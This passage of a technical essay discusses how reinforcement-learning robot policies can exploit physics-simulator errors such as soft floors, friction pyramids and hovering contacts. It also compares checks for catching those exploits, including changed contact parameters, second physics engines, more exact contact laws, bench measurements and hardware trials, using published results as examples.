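Recurrent policies learn about the simulation they are in. After five seconds of handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell correctly in 80 per cent of cases, from the policy's memory, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real robot hand, the recurrent policy reached a median of 13 targets, while two versions without memory in the policy reached medians of 3.5 and 3.

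Akkaya and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They trained a small separate network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether cube size, cube mass, gravity and the time step were each above or below average. Accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode. It rose above 80 per cent for some parameters, including size, but stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for mass. For the time step, they plot a curve but don't state a figure.

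Policies trained on wider randomization ranges stored more information. For block size, accuracy rose from 68 per cent for the policy trained with the least randomization to 83 per cent for the one trained with the most.

The policies also adapted their behaviour. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slower again. Flips also slowed when they redrew the simulation's parameters, and the policy failed more often until it readjusted.

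All of this is evidence that the policies identified the time step, but not that they exploited the simulator. The time step they tested was the duration of an action, which is useful for a policy to track because a hand that can act only every 150 ms has to stop a rolling block earlier than one that can act every 50 ms. The same ability to adapt probably helped the policies on the real robot.

### The missing experiment

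No published experiment appears to train policies with and without step randomization and then count the exploits that survive refinement, so the selection effect has been argued for but not measured.

The nearest recent comparison is in *GzDRL* (2026), which trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor, one with fixed parameters and one with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the policy trained with fixed parameters earned an average reward of 440, compared with 643 for the other. Training and testing used the same simulation framework, so a policy that exploited an error common to all episodes would still have benefited from it in testing.

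An experiment on the selection effect could run as follows:

1. Build a training simulator with two deliberate errors. One depends on the step size, such as the energy growth of explicit Euler. The other does not, such as smoothed friction that lets a loaded block creep. Build a second simulator with neither error to stand in for reality.
2. Train many policies at a single step size and equally many at random step sizes, with different random seeds. Keep the duration of an action and the physical contact parameters the same throughout.
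3. Do this for policies with and without memory.
4. Run a refinement check on every policy, including step sizes well below the training range.
5. Run every policy in the second simulator and record how much return it loses. Then correct the two errors one at a time to find out which one it relied on.
6. Compare the two groups by the number of honest policies, the number of step-independent exploits and the honest share of those that pass.

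The last comparison would also measure the share of step-dependent exploits that randomization turns into honest policies. In the earlier example, a pass became more informative only if that share exceeded 71 per cent. The share will depend on how much reward a policy can gain from the friction error, so the experiment should cover several creep speeds.

A large effect would be easy to detect with 100 training runs per group. If randomization lowered the honest share of passes from 71 to 50 per cent, as in the worst case of that example, the difference would be almost three standard errors. Reliably detecting a drop from 71 to 65 per cent would take about 1,000 runs per group. The 2018 block policy took about 50 hours to train on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, so the first version of the experiment would need much simpler tasks, such as pushing a block.

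Adding deliberate errors to an engine would show whether the selection effect occurs, but not how common it is in ordinary engines. Measuring that would require an unmodified engine, tasks that people train robots for, and trials on real hardware to find out which passing policies don't exploit simulator errors.

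## Checks that can reveal what refinement misses

A refinement check compares two runs with the same limit model, so it can't reveal errors in that model. To find such an error, a tester has to change the limit model, such as its stiffness or friction law, or compare the simulation with a real robot.

### Changing contact parameters one at a time

*Physical AI* describes a replay test that changes the time step, the solver tolerance and the contact parameters. Only the change to the contact parameters alters the limit model. If a behaviour fails when all three change at once, the tester may not learn why. It is better to change one setting and keep everything else fixed, including the policy, the starting states and the time step.

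The tester has to change the parameter enough to expose the exploit. In the sliding-block example, the simulated friction coefficient was 0.3 instead of 0.5. If the tester raises it by 10 per cent, the block still slides 62 cm, past the 60 cm line, and the policy passes. With a 20 per cent increase, the block stops at 57 cm, short of the line, and the policy fails. The range tested should therefore reflect how uncertain the real value is, and a routine 10 per cent may be much too narrow.

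Stiffness often has to be varied over an even wider range. The robot arm that forced a part through a tight slot with about 10 N would need about 190 N if the contacts were ten times as stiff, so an arm limited to 15 N would fail.

Testing two new values for each of six parameters, one parameter at a time, takes 1,200 episodes at 100 episodes per value. Testing every combination of three values per parameter would take 72,900. Changing one parameter at a time is more practical, but a policy can work when friction or stiffness changes separately and still fail on a real floor that differs in both.

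Changing parameters also leaves the form of the contact law unchanged, so a friction pyramid remains a pyramid at any friction coefficient. A tester can expose it by rotating the whole scene, including the robot, by 45° about the vertical. This makes no difference on a uniform real floor, but with a friction pyramid it would change results such as the robot's braking distance. The test works only if the engine keeps its friction axes fixed in the world rather than aligning them with the motion.

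### Recorded actions and reactive policies

After changing a parameter, the tester can replay the recorded actions or let the policy choose new ones, and the same exploit can work in one rerun but fail in the other.

A 2 N motor can shake a 1 kg body off a springy floor by reversing its push every 30 ms. If the tester halves the floor's stiffness, the body's natural period lengthens from 63 to 89 ms, and the recorded pushes no longer match it. Replaying them lifts the body by at most about 1.1 mm, and it would have to rise 2 mm to leave the floor. The replay therefore suggests that the exploit depends on one particular stiffness. But the exploit works on both floors, because a policy that senses the motion can wait about 44 ms between reversals on the softer one, and the body then leaves the floor after roughly 0.12 seconds.

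Replay can also underrate a sound policy, because recorded commands cannot correct for small deviations. So replay is better for finding which setting changed the motion, and reactive runs are better for judging the policy. On the five container tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, HyVLA's success rate was 91.0 per cent when they replayed flagged episodes with a brief cap on the separation speed, but 78.4 per cent in fresh runs with the cap on throughout.

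### Running the policy in a second engine

Running the policy in a second physics engine can change the contact law, the collision code, the integrator and many default settings at once. The tester keeps the policy and the task fixed and tries to match masses, motor gains and friction. The test takes little computing time, and most of the work is rebuilding the robot and the scene so that both engines simulate the same machine.

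In an early example, *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2018) trained a one-legged hopping robot in DART and moved it to MuJoCo. Identical random actions from the same starting state left the robot in clearly different places in the two engines. DART solves for contact forces that prevent overlap, while MuJoCo allows some overlap. The engines differ in the same way on joint limits, and MuJoCo adds joint inertia that DART leaves out. When training randomized only the foot's mass and bounciness, none of the four transfer methods compared produced a policy that worked in MuJoCo.

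More recent results are just as uneven. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid controllers to imitate 14 recorded motions and counted an attempt as a failure if the average position error of the body ever exceeded 0.5 m. Controllers trained in one engine had these success rates:

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
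| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Controllers transferred poorly between IsaacGym and IsaacSim, even though both use PhysX. Simulators that share a contact law can therefore still behave differently, so a failed transfer does not have to come from the contact law.

Agreement between related engines is weak evidence for the opposite reason. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, recorded a real robot picking up and placing a sponge, then replayed the commands in simulation. They fitted the sponge's contact settings in MuJoCo and transferred them unchanged to MJWarp, a GPU version with the same contact model, and to PhysX. The error in the sponge's position changed as follows:

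| Engine | Before fitting | After fitting in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 35.0 mm | 20.8 mm |
| MJWarp | 59.9 mm | 21.8 mm |
| PhysX | 25.5 mm | 524.6 mm |

In PhysX, the gripper no longer lifted the sponge. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is that MuJoCo's soft contact has no exact equivalent in the PhysX version, though they don't rule out other causes. A tester who used only MJWarp as the second engine would have confirmed the fit.

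A second engine can reveal an exploit only if it does not use the same approximation that the exploit depends on. ODE and DART both use friction pyramids, so a policy that gains from the pyramid in one may keep that gain in the other. Similarly, MuJoCo and Drake's SAP solver both use convex models in which sliding bodies hover.

The second engine's settings also affect the result, so a pass is weak evidence if the tester kept adjusting them until the policy passed. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes running one policy for a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The robot's heading oscillated in Isaac Gym, and its feet drifted in MuJoCo. Raising a MuJoCo setting that makes friction harder relative to the normal force nearly eliminated the drift, but the researchers attribute the improvement to unrealistic traction, not to a robust policy.

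A transfer test can also leave out the part of the task where an exploit would matter. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) trained a policy with PhysX to grasp a mug by its handle, then ran it in another engine, Newton, without retraining. Once both gripper pads touched the handle, a standard procedure performed the lift. The test covers the approach and the closing of the gripper, but would not reveal a grip that holds only because of unrealistic friction.

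### Substituting a more exact contact law

A tester can check whether a particular approximation matters by replacing it inside one engine while keeping the robot, collision detection, time step and material parameters the same. Le Lidec and colleagues built their common code base for such comparisons. Drake's Lagged model similarly removes the hover while keeping the rest of the simulation.

Schwarke's team reran the bouncing policy with hard contact and the robot fell, which exposed the trampoline exploit. The robot might also have fallen in a second physics engine, but that engine's other differences would have left the cause in doubt.

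A solver for the exact law is slower and can fail to converge, so it suits a few hundred test episodes better than the billions of steps in a training run. The tester should record whether the solver reached its tolerance at each step, since an unconverged solution is also an approximation.

A more exact contact law also can't correct errors in its inputs. An exact solver will still push pieces apart if the collision code reports a false overlap, and it will still apply a wrong friction coefficient. If the real robot has rubber feet, hard contact may be the less realistic model, so a failure under hard contact doesn't prove that the policy used an exploit.

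### Comparing simulated contacts with real ones

The most direct evidence on the accuracy of contact models comes from Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*. They compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine they searched for the stiffness, damping and friction that best reproduced the tosses:

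| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The time step was about 0.7 ms, and smaller steps did not improve any engine's predictions. A refinement check would therefore not have revealed the remaining errors.

A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which none of the fitted values matches. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each simulator may need a different value to compensate for effects its contact model leaves out. The fitted values suit tumbling cubes but can be badly wrong for other motions. A block launched at 2 m/s should slide 113 cm at the measured friction, but it would slide 204 cm at Drake's fitted value and 57 cm at Bullet's. So a policy trained to slide objects could still exploit a simulator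 that predicts tosses well.

Measurements can test a simulator only on the contacts they record. Acosta and colleagues also used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and compared simulation with measurement over the 50 ms around each landing. They applied the motor torques measured on the real robot in the simulation, which kept the controller's reactions out of the comparison. Many combinations of stiffness and damping fitted about equally well, and the landings gave almost no information about friction because the feet did not slip. In Yang and colleagues' recording of a robot moving a kettle, the error stayed between 29.2 and 29.4 mm whether the simulated kettle weighed 0.4 or 1.6 kg.

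For a particular policy, it is more useful to measure the contacts that earn it its reward:

1. Record the contact forces, overlap depths and sliding speeds in the policy's most successful simulated episodes.
2. Reproduce the most extreme of them on a test bench with the real materials. For a policy that bounces, press on the floor, release it and measure the rebound. For one that slides, drag a weight at the same speed in several directions.
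3. Replay the same forces or motions in the simulator and compare the results.
4. If they disagree, correct the simulator and rerun the policy.

Even when a simulator becomes more accurate, policies trained in it can still fail. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that 18 fine-tuned copies of a learned simulator all predicted the test physics more accurately than the original over one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. The simulators were neural networks and the test robot was itself simulated, so the result may not apply to ordinary physics engines.

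### Testing the policy on a robot

A hardware test measures J_real, the quantity that all the other checks are meant to estimate. The result reflects every simulator error that affects the policy, but it doesn't separate contact errors from camera noise, delays or a worn motor. *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to diagnose errors in the dynamics.

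Real trials are slow and can damage the robot, so there are usually few of them. Even if a policy succeeds in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, a method that uses a few paired trials to estimate the simulator's bias and correct a large number of simulated results. It needs 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials for an estimate of similar precision. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions in the paired trials, so a newly trained policy with a new exploit would need new paired trials.

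For the same reason, a good match between simulated and real scores does not rule out exploits. Yang and colleagues compared simulation and reality in 22 combinations of robot and task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed by 0.04 on average, and their correlation was 0.97. In the newly added experiments, however, the policies had learned from real-robot data, so training could not have adapted them to the simulator's errors. A policy optimized in the same simulator could score just as well there and much worse on the robot.

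### Which check exposes which error

The table assumes that the policy's success depends on the error in question:

| Check | Soft floor | Friction pyramid | Hovering | False overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | no | no | only the part that shrinks with h | not reliably |
| Changed contact parameters | yes (stiffness, damping) | not reliably, but rotating the scene can | yes (dissipation time) | yes (cap on separation speed) |
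| Second engine | if its floor is stiffer | if it uses a round cone | if its friction model avoids the hover | if its collision code differs |
| More exact contact law | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bench measurements | yes (pressing, bouncing) | yes (pushes in several directions) | yes (fast sliding) | only with the same shapes |

A hardware trial can expose any of the four errors, but it does not identify which one caused the failure.

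### When a sound policy fails

A policy that uses no exploit can also fail when the physics differs from that of the training simulator, even if the only difference is a default setting. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' rotors to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive inertia, none of the study's reported test runs in MuJoCo failed.

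Yang and colleagues found a clearer false alarm. In separate recordings, a real robot passed a shuttlecock and a pen from one hand to the other and put each in a container. When Yang and colleagues replayed the successful commands in PhysX, both objects rolled away before the gripper closed. The same happened in MuJoCo once they removed its rolling friction, which points to missing rolling friction as the likely cause in PhysX. Adding rotational damping let both handovers succeed in PhysX. But the pen needed so much damping that its spin would die away within a few milliseconds, and Yang and colleagues do not regard this as a measurement of real rolling friction. Damping that strong could also hide a careless policy's mistakes, because the pen would hardly roll.

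When many policies are sound, a check that raises false alarms can reject a large number of them. Suppose 50 honest policies and 20 step-independent exploits have passed a refinement check, as in the earlier example, and a second engine rejects 80 per cent of the exploits and 30 per cent of the honest policies. The 39 policies that pass include 35 honest ones, which raises the honest share from 71 to 90 per cent, but 15 of the 31 rejected policies are also honest. If the engine rejected both kinds at the same rate, a pass would be no evidence that a policy is honest.

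A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate by running controllers that already work on the real robot in the second engine. If these also fail, the engine or its settings are probably at fault. The learned-simulator audit offers tentative support for using a known policy this way. In a secondary test, running the original researchers' walking policy inside each simulator ranked the simulators well by the quality of the policies they later produced. If the known controllers pass and the new policy fails, the tester can change the differences between the engines one at a time until the failure disappears, then measure the responsible property on the real robot.

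### Keeping some checks out of training

Any of these checks loses value once training uses it. If designers randomize stiffness over a wide range during training, a test within that range repeats the training conditions. If they train in two engines, they select for behaviour that works in both, including exploits of errors the engines share. As with the time step, adding a check to training makes a pass more informative only if enough of the training runs that would have produced exploits instead produce behaviour that doesn't depend on simulator errors.

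Scores in the training engines can be misleading. Lei and colleagues trained controllers in IsaacSim and Genesis together. The controllers succeeded in every attempt in both engines, but in only 40 per cent of attempts in IsaacGym and 10 per cent in MuJoCo. When Lei and colleagues added IsaacGym to the training, success there rose to 93 per cent. Success in MuJoCo, which they never used for training, is a better measure of how much the controllers improved. It rose from 10 to about 56 per cent, so the third engine helped considerably, though much less than the 93 per cent in IsaacGym might suggest. The controllers may not have used exploits at all. The low scores show only that they depended on features of their training engines.

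This is also the main argument against reserving engines for testing. If Lei and colleagues had held back IsaacGym, they would have had a second independent test but a much worse controller. Training in all three engines took 5.0 seconds per iteration, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone, so computing time was little reason to leave one out. They also report that controllers trained in several engines worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but they give no success rates for those trials and no results for single-engine controllers on the same robot.

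A reasonable compromise is to train with the variations that improve the policy most and reserve for testing at least one engine whose contact law and collision code differ from those used in training. Parameter ranges can be split the same way, with the extreme values kept for testing. Some hardware trials should play no part in fitting the simulator or choosing the policy. *Physical AI* makes the general point that real-world trials used to select a policy cannot certify it.

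A reserved test can still influence training if people use its results to decide what to retrain or keep. Suppose an exploit has a 10 per cent chance of passing in the reserved engine by luck, and a team keeps retraining and resubmitting until something passes. If every submission is an exploit and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 88 per cent. In the hopping-robot study, Yu and colleagues openly used this kind of selection: they trained a family of policies in DART, tried them in MuJoCo and kept the one with the highest reward there. This is a sensible way to adapt a policy to a new environment, but MuJoCo could no longer serve as an independent test of the chosen policy.
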